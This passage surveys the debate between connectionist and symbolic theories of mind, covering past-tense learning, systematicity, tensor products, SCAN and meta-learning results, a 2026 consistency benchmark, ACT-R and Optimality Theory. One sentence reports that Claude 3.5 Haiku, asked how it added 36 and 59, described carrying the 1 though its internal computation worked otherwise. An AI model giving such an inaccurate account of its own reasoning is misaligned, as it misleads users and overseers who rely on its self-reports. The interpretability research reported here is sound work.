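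This shows that a network can produce a perfectly regular pattern by analogy. A linguist who looked only at the regular adjectives could not have told whether the network was using a rule or analogy. The result doesn't show that people do the same, and GPT-J had read far more than any person could. But the experiment tests the question better than the early arguments about "walked" did, because the two explanations predict different results.

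### What each side gave up

Pinker and his colleagues kept the rule but conceded much else. Pinker and Prince replaced the older theory's list of exceptions with a network of associations, which would let people form "glang" by analogy with "rang". This was a large concession, because it accepted Rumelhart and McClelland's kind of explanation for every irregular verb. Pinker and Ullman also wrote only that a rule "can" compute regular forms, which allows for people memorizing some of them. Pinker's side has not accepted that the associative memory represents all verbs and contributes to every past tense. Seidenberg and Plaut argue that if it does, the theory becomes the same as its rival and the rule is unnecessary.

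The connectionists kept the idea of a single process but gave up most of the original model. They abandoned the triples, the sudden change in training and the attempt to predict the past tense from sound alone. They also had to drop the suggestion that the 1986 network already accounted for the main facts about children. Seidenberg and Plaut compare the later work to Whack-A-Mole, because each new model solved one problem and another appeared. As of 2014, no single model covered all the major findings.

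Seidenberg and Plaut say it isn't clear who won, although both had built connectionist models and they criticize Pinker's theory far more than their own. One reason they give is that each side took credit for its successes and blamed its failures on something outside the theory. Pinker's side could say that people produced "glang" because memory had interfered with the rule, and connectionists could blame the coding when a network produced "membled". Seidenberg and Plaut think the second excuse is better, because researchers can change the coding and see whether the error goes away. That is fair, but the excuse holds only if someone builds the improved model and it handles the earlier findings too.

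The past tense was also too simple to settle the larger disagreement over whether language has principles of its own or depends on the same kinds of learning as the rest of thought. English verbs have few endings and lack the complicated structure of sentences, on which linguists had based their strongest arguments. By the 1990s, many linguists had in any case stopped using rules of the old kind. Prince himself developed a theory with Paul Smolensky in which grammar consists of constraints that speakers can violate, an idea with roots in connectionism.

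Researchers still learned a great deal from the argument. They found that regular verbs have families too, that people like "mice-eater" less than "mouse-eater", and that patients who have difficulty saying "flaked" also have difficulty with "strict". Seidenberg and Plaut also credit the argument with helping to turn language research towards the statistical patterns that learners pick up, including infants who use the order of syllables to find where words begin. They regret that few of the researchers who took up this idea still build models to explain how the learning works.

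## Whether networks can explain systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument was about whole thoughts, so research on English verbs could not test it. Anyone who can think that Ann sees Bill can also think that Bill sees Ann, and they held that networks give us no reason to expect this. Connectionists have often answered by building a network that gets rearranged sentences right. This shows that networks can behave systematically, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds always do.

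The cognitive scientists Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences. It has two names, a and b, and one relation, R, so its speakers can say aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store these as a list, without dividing any of them into parts. It would then behave perfectly systematically, and a list is probably the most efficient method for such a small language. But suppose every speaker knows all four sentences. The list doesn't explain why nobody knows only three, since a list of three would work just as well. A rule that allows either name on either side of R does explain it, because anyone who has the rule has all four sentences.

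Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a symbol system, so a network's correct answers could not refute them. A network's mistakes are more informative, because a network that can't process "Bill sees Ann" can't explain why people can.

### Doubts about people

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists did not take up the challenge because they thought the supposed regularities were not real. For example, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that we may happily say an animal thinks a lion wants to eat it, but we have no reason to suppose that the same animal could think that it wants to eat the lion.

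This is a good reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's bet that animals are systematic too, but it works less well for adults who speak a language. People who understand "John drank the wine" also understand "The wine drank John", because they have to understand the second sentence to know that it is absurd. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) defended the claim that thought is systematic against its critics.

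People do make mistakes that a perfectly systematic mind would not, and defenders of the claim that thought is systematic blame the circumstances. In Goodale and Mascarenhas's example, someone who has had an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill might respond differently to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and "Claire introduced Dan to Ed", despite being equally able to understand both. This explanation is reasonable, but a connectionist could excuse a network's mistakes in the same way. One way to check such an excuse is to use the test that Fodor and Pylyshyn applied to sentences with too many embedded clauses. If extra time or a pencil and paper removes the mistake, the person already had the ability.

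### The extra assumption behind symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that an engineer could build a network that represents "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". In the 1990s the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbolic systems can have the same gap.

Goodale and Mascarenhas, who defend the original argument, describe in a footnote a symbolic system that isn't systematic. Their example uses the names Ann, Bill and Claire and the relation "x introduced y to z". The usual rule allows any name in any of the three places, but a different rule allows only Ann in the first place and only Bill and Claire in the others. A system with this second rule still builds its expressions out of symbols, and the meaning of each expression still depends on its parts. But it can represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Systematicity therefore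 doesn't follow from the use of symbols without the further assumption that the rules treat all names alike.

Aizawa thought that a good explanation should not depend on an assumption added just to get the right result. His example from astronomy was Venus, which never appears more than about 47 degrees from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could reproduce this by assuming that the centre of the small circle on which Venus moved stayed in line with the Sun, but nothing else in his system required that. In Copernicus's system, Venus stays near the Sun in the sky because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. Aizawa concluded that neither the symbolic nor the connectionist approach explains systematicity as well as Copernicus explained the position of Venus.

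Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that the restricted rule is more complicated and would need special justification, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". They add that Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with this answer, so they looked for a mathematical definition of the symbolic theories that have to be systematic.

The answer has some force because a single assumption about the rules covers every rearrangement, whereas a network with one unit per thought needs a separate explanation for each unit. But a rule that is simple to write down may not be easy for a brain to develop, and nobody knows which rules are easy. The comparison also uses a very crude kind of network. Networks that represent a thought by combining patterns for its parts don't need a unit for every thought.

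### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky took the challenge seriously and did not think networks had already met it. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he wrote that it was "far from clear" whether they had enough computational power for high-level tasks. To give networks structure, he proposed the tensor product representation, which *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* presented as a general way to bind values to variables. In a sentence, the variables are roles, such as the one who sees, and the values are whoever fills them.

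Suppose the pattern (1, 0) over two units stands for Ann and (0, 1) stands for Bill. Two more patterns stand for roles, (0.6, 0.8) for the agent, who does the seeing, and (0.8, −0.6) for the patient, whom the agent sees. (The verb would need a role of its own, which is left out here to keep the numbers few.)

To put Ann in the role of agent, the network multiplies each number in the pattern for Ann by each number in the pattern for agent. The products form a grid, called the outer product, with one row for each number in Ann's pattern and one column for each number in the agent pattern. The network does the same for Bill as patient and then adds the two grids.

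```
Ann as agent       Bill as patient      "Ann sees Bill"

0.6   0.8            0     0              0.6   0.8
 0     0       +    0.8  -0.6       =     0.8  -0.6
```

These four numbers are the activities of four units. The network recovers who did the seeing by multiplying the grid by the agent's pattern. The top row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the pattern for Ann. Multiplying the grid by the patient's pattern gives (0, 1), the pattern for Bill.

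"Bill sees Ann" produces a different grid:

```
0.8  -0.6
0.6   0.8
```

Multiplying this one by the agent's pattern gives (0, 1), so Bill is now the one who sees. If the network had added the two names instead, both sentences would have produced (1, 1) and been indistinguishable.

The method recovers each name perfectly because the two role patterns are at right angles, so multiplying one by the other gives zero. If the patient's pattern were (1, 0) instead, it would overlap with the agent's, and the answer to "who sees?" would be (1, 0.6), which is Ann with a good deal of Bill mixed in. A network with overlapping roles should therefore sometimes confuse who saw whom, as people do in a hurry. The code of an ordinary symbol system gives no reason to expect this particular mistake.

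Tensor products alone do not solve a problem Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised, which is how a network could represent "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" together without mixing up the couples. If the network adds both sentences into one grid, asking for the agent returns John and Bill added together. The philosopher Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes the solution, which is to treat each finished sentence as a filler and give it a role of its own, such as the left or right half of a conjunction. The drawback is that each level of embedding doubles the size of the representation. Binding the four-number grid to another two-number role takes eight numbers, and ten levels would take 4,096.

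### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in a collection in 1991). They argued that a tensor product does not really contain its parts. In the classical sense, they held, one expression is part of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an actual instance of it. Anyone who writes "Ann sees Bill" also writes "Ann", but a network can represent the sentence without activating a separate pattern for Ann.

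This point looks minor in the grids above only because Ann's pattern uses a single unit, which gives her the whole top row. If Ann were (0.6, 0.8) and Bill were (0.8, −0.6), every unit would combine contributions from both of them. For example, the top left number for "Ann sees Bill" would be 1, with 0.36 coming from Ann and 0.64 from Bill.

As Aydede reads the objection, the real worry was about causes. A part that isn't there can't affect what happens next, so Fodor and McLaughlin thought that the network's processing could not depend on the structure of the sentence. But a small calculation shows that it can. Suppose the network multiplies the grid for "Ann sees Bill" by this one:

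```
0.96   0.28
0.28  -0.96
```

The result is exactly the grid for "Bill sees Ann". Because the multiplication changes only the roles, the same multiplication exchanges agent and patient in every sentence of this form, including sentences about people new to the network. The network never recovers either name in the process. In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers did something similar with codes a network had learned. He trained one network to compress sentences into single patterns, and a second to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive.

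These examples show that some processes that depend on structure don't need explicit parts, but not how far the method extends. Aydede concluded in 1997 that nobody yet knew whether networks could do without explicit parts in general.

Fodor and McLaughlin's better objection was that Smolensky's networks don't explain why thought is systematic. Smolensky could design a network that represents "Bill sees Ann" whenever it represents "Ann sees Bill", but he could also design one that doesn't. Nothing about networks in general requires them to use tensor products, or to let every name combine with every role. This is true, but by Aizawa's argument, nothing about symbol systems in general requires them to let every name combine with every role either.

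By the 1990s the two sides could not agree on what would count as an answer. McLaughlin states the challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that doesn't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, argued that Smolensky's method escapes the dilemma because it accounts for systematic representation without implementing a classical system. The philosopher Tim van Gelder also thought such networks were not classical, since they lack explicit parts.

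Aydede disagreed with both of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined a classical system as one whose representations have combinatorial structure and whose processes respond to that structure. Their definition didn't specify how a machine must physically do this, so a network that does it with tensor products has a language of thought, even if a new and exciting kind. This seems right as a reading of the definition, but it makes the symbolic approach easier to defend by weakening its claims. *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the classical view was known to have conceded the point in print, and Fodor (1997) was still arguing in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution did not work.

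### Networks that could not "jump twice"

Smolensky designed his codes by hand. By 2017, recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read, could translate well between languages. Researchers could therefore ask whether an ordinary network would become systematic just by learning from examples. Lake and Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), using an artificial language called SCAN.

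SCAN has 13 words, which form 20,910 commands. A network has to translate each command into a series of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of their networks and trained nearly all of them five times in each experiment.

| What the network practised | What it then had to do | Best average score |
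|---|---|---|
| A random 80 per cent of all commands | The other 20 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| Commands that take up to 22 actions | Commands that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 per cent |
| "Turn left" alone, and other verbs in every combination | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3 per cent |
| "Jump" alone, and other verbs in every combination | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2 per cent |

The first result was better than it looks, because one network reached about 93 per cent accuracy after training on only 4 per cent of the commands. The last result was the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Someone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean should also understand "jump twice".

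"Turn left" was easier because the training data included the action LTURN in many other commands, such as "walk left", but included JUMP only as the translation of "jump" by itself. The network's internal patterns reflected this difference. On a scale where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction, "run" and "walk" scored 0.65, but "jump" and "walk" scored only 0.13. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, the score on new combinations rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it rose to 88.4 per cent. The network could learn how "jump" combines with other words, but only gradually, whereas a rule would allow it to do so in a single step.

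Even the successful networks had strange gaps. One that had practised "turn left" correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who could follow only the harder command, and Fodor and Pylyshyn said that minds like this do not exist.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. It also cited an experiment by Adam Liska and colleagues, who trained identical networks from different random starting weights on a task that required them to compose functions. A few of the networks learned to do so compositionally. A connectionist can take this as proof that an ordinary network can be systematic. The result also supports Fodor and McLaughlin, since most networks with the same design did not become systematic.

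### Practice at generalizing

Five years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) got almost perfect results on "jump" with a different kind of training, described in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million weights. They trained it on 100,000 short exercises, each in a new artificial language with its own words and rules. Each exercise gave the network some translated examples and new commands to translate. Researchers call this meta-learning because the training teaches the network to learn from examples. After training, the network's weights no longer changed, so it had to work out each new language from the examples alone.

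They also tested people, which almost nobody in this dispute had done. Twenty-five adults saw 14 examples from a language of seven invented words and then translated 10 new commands into rows of coloured circles. Four words name colours, including "dax" (red), "wif" (green) and "lug" (blue). The other three are functions. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. So "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

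People gave the expected answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when it was longer than any of the examples. About a quarter of their mistakes came from translating every word as a single circle, as though "fep" were a colour. The network gave the expected answer 82.4 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent of the time when it was longer than any of the examples. When the network always gave its most likely answer, instead of choosing among answers according to their probability, the best of its training runs made no mistakes.

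The close match between 80.7 and 82.4 is less impressive because Lake and Baroni deliberately included wrong answers in the training exercises, of the kinds people give and at roughly the rate people give them. Even so, 56.3 per cent of the network's mistakes came from translating word by word, compared with 24.4 per cent of people's. A symbolic program that knew the rules and had the same biases predicted people's answers just as well on this task. The network predicted people's answers better than the program in a second experiment, in which 29 people guessed what invented phrases meant without seeing any examples. But for that experiment Lake and Baroni had trained the network on other participants' guesses.

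On SCAN, the network with meta-learning got 0.22 per cent of the "jump" commands wrong, while the same kind of network without it got 99.27 per cent wrong. Lake and Baroni kept swapping the meanings of words during training, so the network could not rely on what a verb had meant before and had to treat one verb much like another. Aizawa said symbolic theorists need to justify this assumption, which here came from the training exercises rather than from the network's design. The training didn't help with longer sequences of actions, all of which the network got wrong.

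Lake and Baroni wrote that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They admitted that the network doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalization it has not practised, and that no child learns from exercises like the ones used to train it. They suggested that children may still become systematic through practice, since preschoolers combine functions better than infants do and children get better at learning words. If so, networks could explain why adults are systematic, but only with an account of where children get that practice.

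### New commands and slightly new rules

In June 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the 2023 network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They kept the three functions and the examples the same, and generated 100 new commands to translate. They tried each command with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 commands, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

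The network failed on some phrases that were very similar to ones it could handle. In the study's notation, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "after" swaps its two sides. The examples show one colour word only by itself. If that word is "yellow", the network could handle the pattern in "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice". When the first word is changed to "red", the correct answer is three yellows followed by red, yellow, red, and the network gave answers of this form only 46 per cent of the time.

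Presenting the examples in random order raised this to 64 per cent. If answers that group the words differently are also counted as correct, the two scores rise to 70 and 86 per cent. But neither the order of the examples nor the colour should matter to a systematic learner. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62 per cent of the time when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow.

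Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule for "thrice" so that it repeated a colour some other number of times. During training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, although it became less reliable towards eight. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to show it just once. For those two rules, it could not even copy an answer that was already among its examples. New networks trained without any rules that produced four circles could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though they had been trained on three and five.

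These failures seem to refute the claim that this network is systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give the new commands to people, who might find some of them hard too, but it would be surprising if anyone could repeat a colour three or five times and not four. Their broader conclusion, that current networks with generic designs do not behave systematically, goes beyond the evidence. They tested one small network from 2023 and some close variants. The largest model they discuss, GPT-4, is also from 2023 and scored 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task.

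### How consistent current models are

The best models of late 2026 get simple questions right almost every time, so one correct answer no longer shows much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether models are consistently right. Each of its 136 groups contains an original question and three variants that change names, clause order or picture details but require the same reasoning. The variants resemble Fodor and Pylyshyn's rearrangements, although Kelly and colleagues did not design the test to settle that argument.

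Eighteen models answered each question six times. The first score calculated from these answers is how often a model would be right on a single try. The second is how often it would be right on all four tries at each of the four questions in a group, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 per cent | 92.4 per cent |
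| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 per cent | 86.9 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 per cent | 85.8 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 per cent | 83.4 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 per cent | 80.5 per cent |

These five models averaged about 86 per cent on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right so many times. If a model lacked the ability that a group of questions tests, it should tend to fail all four. But among the top 12 models, most of the groups with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 per cent chance of getting a given question right four times in a row. If its failures on the four variants were independent, it would pass a whole group 0.938⁴, or 77.4 per cent, of the time. It actually passed 80.5 per cent, only slightly more, so failing one question is only weak evidence that the model will fail the others.

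Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points, made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers, so many of these gaps may not be the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn said real minds do not have. Two pictures can require the same reasoning but differ in how easy they are to see, for instance if one object hides part of another. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent on the stricter measure for groups of mathematical and rule-following questions, which leaves little room for gaps.

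Extra reasoning before answering also raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on the mathematical groups, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on the visual groups. By the pencil-and-paper test, its mistakes in mathematics came mostly from how it used an ability it already had, but many of its visual mistakes did not.

One kind of mistake does look unsystematic. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle even though Kelly and colleagues had changed an important detail. A reasoner that responded only to the question's structure would not default to the familiar answer, though people sometimes do.

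Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores do not show how often models fail on simple questions in general. They also do not show that people are more consistent, because nobody gave people the variants. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. If their mistakes were as scattered as the models', they would get all four questions in a group right only about 68 per cent of the time (0.908⁴).

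### What would settle the two questions

To settle whether networks behave as systematically as people, researchers need to give networks and people the same problems and the same variants, several times each. Lake and Baroni tested people on only ten commands, and Kelly and colleagues tested them only on the original questions. A good test would use written problems, so that trouble seeing a problem could not be mistaken for poor reasoning, and would change names, word order and the number of repetitions one at a time. A network would be as systematic as people if its accuracy fell no further than theirs after each change, but not if it kept failing on yellow when people had no trouble with any colour.

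No score on such a test could explain why minds are systematic. Researchers would have to show that a network's design and realistic training almost always lead to systematic thought. They could train many networks of one design from different starting weights, on roughly the language a child hears and without exercises in recombining words. If nearly all of them became systematic, and only contrived training produced one that understood "Ann sees Bill" but not "Bill sees Ann", networks would explain the regularity at least as well as symbols do. If only a few became systematic, as in Liska's experiment, Fodor and McLaughlin's objection would stand against that design.

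Researchers could also look inside the successful networks for separate codes for names and roles, then swap the roles and check whether the network's output now identifies Bill as the one who sees. If it did, Aydede would say the network had learned a language of thought, while van Gelder would say it was an example of how to do without one.

Defenders of the symbolic approach need a result of their own. They would have to find an independent reason why the mind's rules treat all names alike, perhaps in how children learn or how brains develop, and use it to predict where systematicity should break down. Dennett's animal would be a good first test case, if researchers could find out what it thinks about lions.

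## Whether the two approaches compete, and what each has produced

A network that handles both "Ann sees Bill" and "Bill sees Ann" may be carrying out symbolic rules, or it may work in a way that makes the rules unnecessary. If it is carrying out rules, the symbolic and connectionist approaches describe the same mind at different levels, and both can be right. If the rules are unnecessary, one of the approaches is wrong about how people think. Pinker and Prince distinguished these two possibilities, along with a third, at the start of their 1988 critique of the past-tense model.

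### Networks that carry out, replace or revise rules

In what Pinker and Prince called implementational connectionism, networks supply the basic operations, such as matching an input against memory, and symbolic rules describe how these operations fit together. In eliminative connectionism, networks replace the rules. No part of the network corresponds to any step in the symbolic account, which is only a rough summary of what the network does. In revisionist symbol processing, the mind does use symbols, but knowing which operations networks perform easily leads theorists to symbols and rules they would not otherwise have considered.

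Under each possibility, researchers should find something different when they look inside a system, damage it or watch it learn. The table gives these predictions for the sum 36 + 59.

| | Partway through the sum | During learning | After damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks carry out the rules | Some state stands for the carried 1 | Carrying arrives as a separate step | The system can lose carrying alone |
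| Networks replace the rules | No state stands for any step | Answers improve without separate steps | Answers get worse, but no single step disappears |
| Networks revise the rules | States stand for steps that nobody expected | Unexpected steps arrive separately | The system can lose one of the unexpected steps |

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. One part of the network estimated that the answer was around 92. Another part computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these results gave 95. Both parts have a clear meaning, but neither is a step that children learn at school, so this fits the third possibility best. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

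Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks carry out the rules, as a computer's circuits carry out a program. Pinker and Prince placed Rumelhart and McClelland at the other extreme, because the latter two had written that "the child need not figure out what the rules are". But Pinker and Prince also cited a chapter that Rumelhart and McClelland wrote with Hinton as an example of the implementational view. Classifying particular claims is therefore safer than classifying people. Pinker and Prince themselves opposed eliminating rules from language but were willing to let a network of associations handle irregular verbs.

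### Smolensky's approximation

Smolensky is the hardest to classify because he gave different answers for different kinds of thinking. A beginner in physics looks up Ohm's law and applies it one step at a time. Smolensky agreed that a symbolic program describes this well, and suggested that a network could apply the rules by storing them as patterns of activity and retrieving them one by one. An expert often sees the answer without working through steps. Smolensky attributed this intuition to the activity of many units, each standing for something finer than any concept we have a word for. He called this level of description subsymbolic, and placed it between the levels of symbols and nerve cells.

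Smolensky held that exact laws of intuition exist only at the subsymbolic level, and that symbolic accounts are approximations. He wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for many connectionists if networks turned out merely to implement symbolic programs.

A network he built with Mary Riley shows what he meant by an approximation. It answers questions about a particular circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when one of the resistances increases. For a single resistor, the voltage, current and resistance can each rise, fall or stay the same, which makes 27 combinations. Ohm's law allows only 13 of them. If current and resistance both rise, for example, voltage must rise too, but if current rises and resistance falls, voltage may do any of the three. The network has units for the allowed combinations, each connected to the changes it contains, but no unit for the law itself.

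When a problem has one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it always finds that answer, and it settles the parts in nearly the same order as a production system would. With too little time, it makes mistakes. If the facts it receives contradict each other, it satisfies as many of the constraints as it can, whereas in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Rumelhart and McClelland had already compared symbolic theories to Newton's mechanics. Quantum mechanics explains where Newton's laws succeed and where they fail, and Smolensky wanted a theory of networks to explain in the same way when people appear to follow rules and when they stop. His circuit network makes the comparison more specific by giving an example of these conditions, but he and Riley built its expertise in by hand, and it doesn't establish that physicists think this way.

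The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, in a commentary printed with his article, asked what it could mean for a symbolic theory to be approximately true. Symbolic theories explain behaviour by structured representations and operations on them. If the mind contains neither, the theory may predict behaviour correctly, but its explanation is wrong. If the mind contains both, the network is an implementation of the symbolic theory after all. This is a good objection, but it overlooks the possibility that a network contains approximate structure that still affects what it does. In 1988 nobody knew whether trained networks contained such structure.

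Smolensky expected many existing research strategies to remain "viable and productive" even if connectionism succeeded completely, and he did not want connectionists to take over the whole field. He thought that knowledge in a person's head and knowledge in a science serve different purposes. A speaker's knowledge of English might consist of an enormous number of connection strengths, but a science of English should still consist of laws that people can write down, teach and check.

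### Why the implementation matters to psychology

Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word "implementation" to suggest that psychologists could leave the study of networks to others. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted the word but rejected the suggestion, which they said depends on assuming autonomy, the idea that theorists can specify how thinking works without knowing what carries it out.

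Their reply to the hundred-step argument uses a simple method of addition, which moves 1 at a time from the second number to the first until the second is 0. The method always gives the right answer, but adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 this way takes a million rounds, and most people can do the sum in under a second. A psychologist who knows roughly how many steps the brain can take in a second can therefore rule this method out, even if the limit is 1,000 or 10,000 steps rather than a hundred.

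They also argued that networks could help with everyday reasoning, which is full of exceptions. Someone who sees Fred pass the window at nine each morning expects him to buy a newspaper. The expectation fails on Christmas Day, or if someone is mugging Fred, or if he is already reading *The Times*. A symbolic program has to list the exceptions or sort them into categories such as "distracting situations". However, a road accident might distract Fred from buying a paper but not from getting to work, so each rule needs its own version of the category.

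A network with distributed representations can handle some of this without a list of exceptions. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, its weights change. Because its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, it will also tend to predict that gorillas like onions, and it can later learn that they don't. Chater and Oaksford admitted that such models were embryonic, and this example covers very little of common sense. Large language models have since made the argument much stronger, because they answer questions about cases like Fred's sensibly even though nobody listed the exceptions.

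Chater and Oaksford are right that psychologists would have little left to test if they set aside everything that depends on the implementation, including memory limits and the effects of brain damage. Both approaches can therefore contribute to psychology even if networks only implement a symbolic system. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still be right that thought also has an exact symbolic description, since a computer runs its program even though its speed depends on its chips.

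### What symbolic research went on to produce

Some symbolic researchers built cognitive architectures, which are programs meant to contain the fixed machinery of the mind. To model a task, a researcher adds knowledge and leaves the machinery unchanged. This partly answers the complaint that a theorist can always add a rule to fit the data. Newell developed one such architecture, Soar, with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, count architectures such as Soar among the most influential models of human cognition of the past half century.

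John Anderson's ACT-R, a successor to ACT*, shows how precise such a model can be. It combines production rules with a memory in which every fact has a numerical activation,

B = ln(Σ tₖ^(−0.5))

where tₖ is the number of seconds since the k-th time the person used the fact. In the simplest version, the time needed to recall the fact is proportional to e^(−B), which is 1 divided by the sum. Suppose someone used one fact 100 seconds ago, and another both 100 and 25 seconds ago. The sums are 0.1 and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the second fact should take a third as long to recall. An experimenter can check this with a stopwatch. The equation has more in common with a network than with the Logic Theorist, so ACT-R's successes don't belong entirely to the symbolic side.

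Anderson's group also turned production rules for algebra into teaching software that compares each step a student takes with the rules. In 2014 John Pane and colleagues reported a trial in which schools in seven American states used either this software with its accompanying lessons or their usual course. They found no significant benefit in the first year. In the second, high-school students using the new course gained enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. This is a practical result, though the lessons as well as the software may have produced it.

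Program induction is a newer approach, in which learning means finding a small program that could have produced the examples. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied it to handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. Their system describes a character by the strokes that draw it and how they join. Given one example, it looks for a program that makes the image likely and is itself likely, judging by how people draw other characters:

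P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

In one test, people and machines saw a single example of a new character and had to find the same character among twenty drawn by someone else. People made mistakes 4.5 per cent of the time, a system built by Lake and colleagues 3.3 per cent, and a standard deep network 13.5 per cent. Lake and colleagues had given their system the idea of a stroke in advance, which helps a great deal with handwriting but not with most other tasks.

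Other symbolic strategies have done badly. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements. After decades of work and millions of statements, it had not given computers the everyday understanding he hoped for. Translation programs based on rules of grammar also disappointed their designers. These failures don't contradict Smolensky's prediction, but only because he said that "many" strategies would stay productive, which is hard to disprove.

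### What network research went on to produce

Reading aloud gave connectionists a problem much like the past tense. "Pint", for example, does not rhyme with "mint", "hint" and "lint". In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and McClelland trained a network to convert spelling to sound on 2,897 English words of one syllable, and it mispronounced only 77 of them. It contained no pronunciation rules or dictionary. Like people, it had difficulty with irregular words mainly when they were rare.

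Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland's reading network was much worse than people at pronouncing invented words, which critics took as evidence that readers use rules. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues, including Seidenberg and McClelland, changed how the network represented letters and sounds, after which it read invented words about as well as people do. They also used their networks to explain why some patients who lose the meanings of words read "pint" to rhyme with "mint". A rival program by Max Coltheart and colleagues, which has both pronunciation rules and a dictionary, reproduces many of the same findings. The networks showed that fluent reading of new words is possible without a list of rules, but they did not settle whether people use one.

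Networks had their first decisive practical success in vision. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with several layers, trained by backpropagation, in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Entrants could make five guesses for each picture. The network missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Rumelhart had found the same basic learning method too slow for large problems in the 1980s. It worked in 2012 mostly because computers were faster and there were over a million labelled photographs to train on.

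These networks were also useful for explaining the brain. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognizing objects, the better its units predicted the responses of nerve cells in a monkey's visual cortex, even though nobody had trained the networks to imitate those cells. But networks that predict these responses well can still recognize objects differently from people. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People usually identified it as a cat, while standard networks usually classified it as an elephant.

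### Optimality Theory

In 1993 Prince and Smolensky, who came from opposite sides of the dispute, circulated Optimality Theory, a theory of grammar that uses ideas from both. In older theories of pronunciation, rules applied in order, each changing the result of the one before. In Optimality Theory, a speaker's grammar is a ranked set of constraints, and a word is pronounced in whichever possible way best satisfies them, even if it breaks some of them.

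The German word for "wheel" is *Rad*. Its plural, *Räder*, has a "d" sound, so we can suppose that speakers store the word with a "d". But they pronounce the singular with a final "t". Two constraints are enough to describe this change.

| Possible pronunciation | No voiced consonant at the end | Keep the stored sounds |
|---|---|---|
| "rad" | Broken | Satisfied |
| "rat" | Satisfied | Broken |

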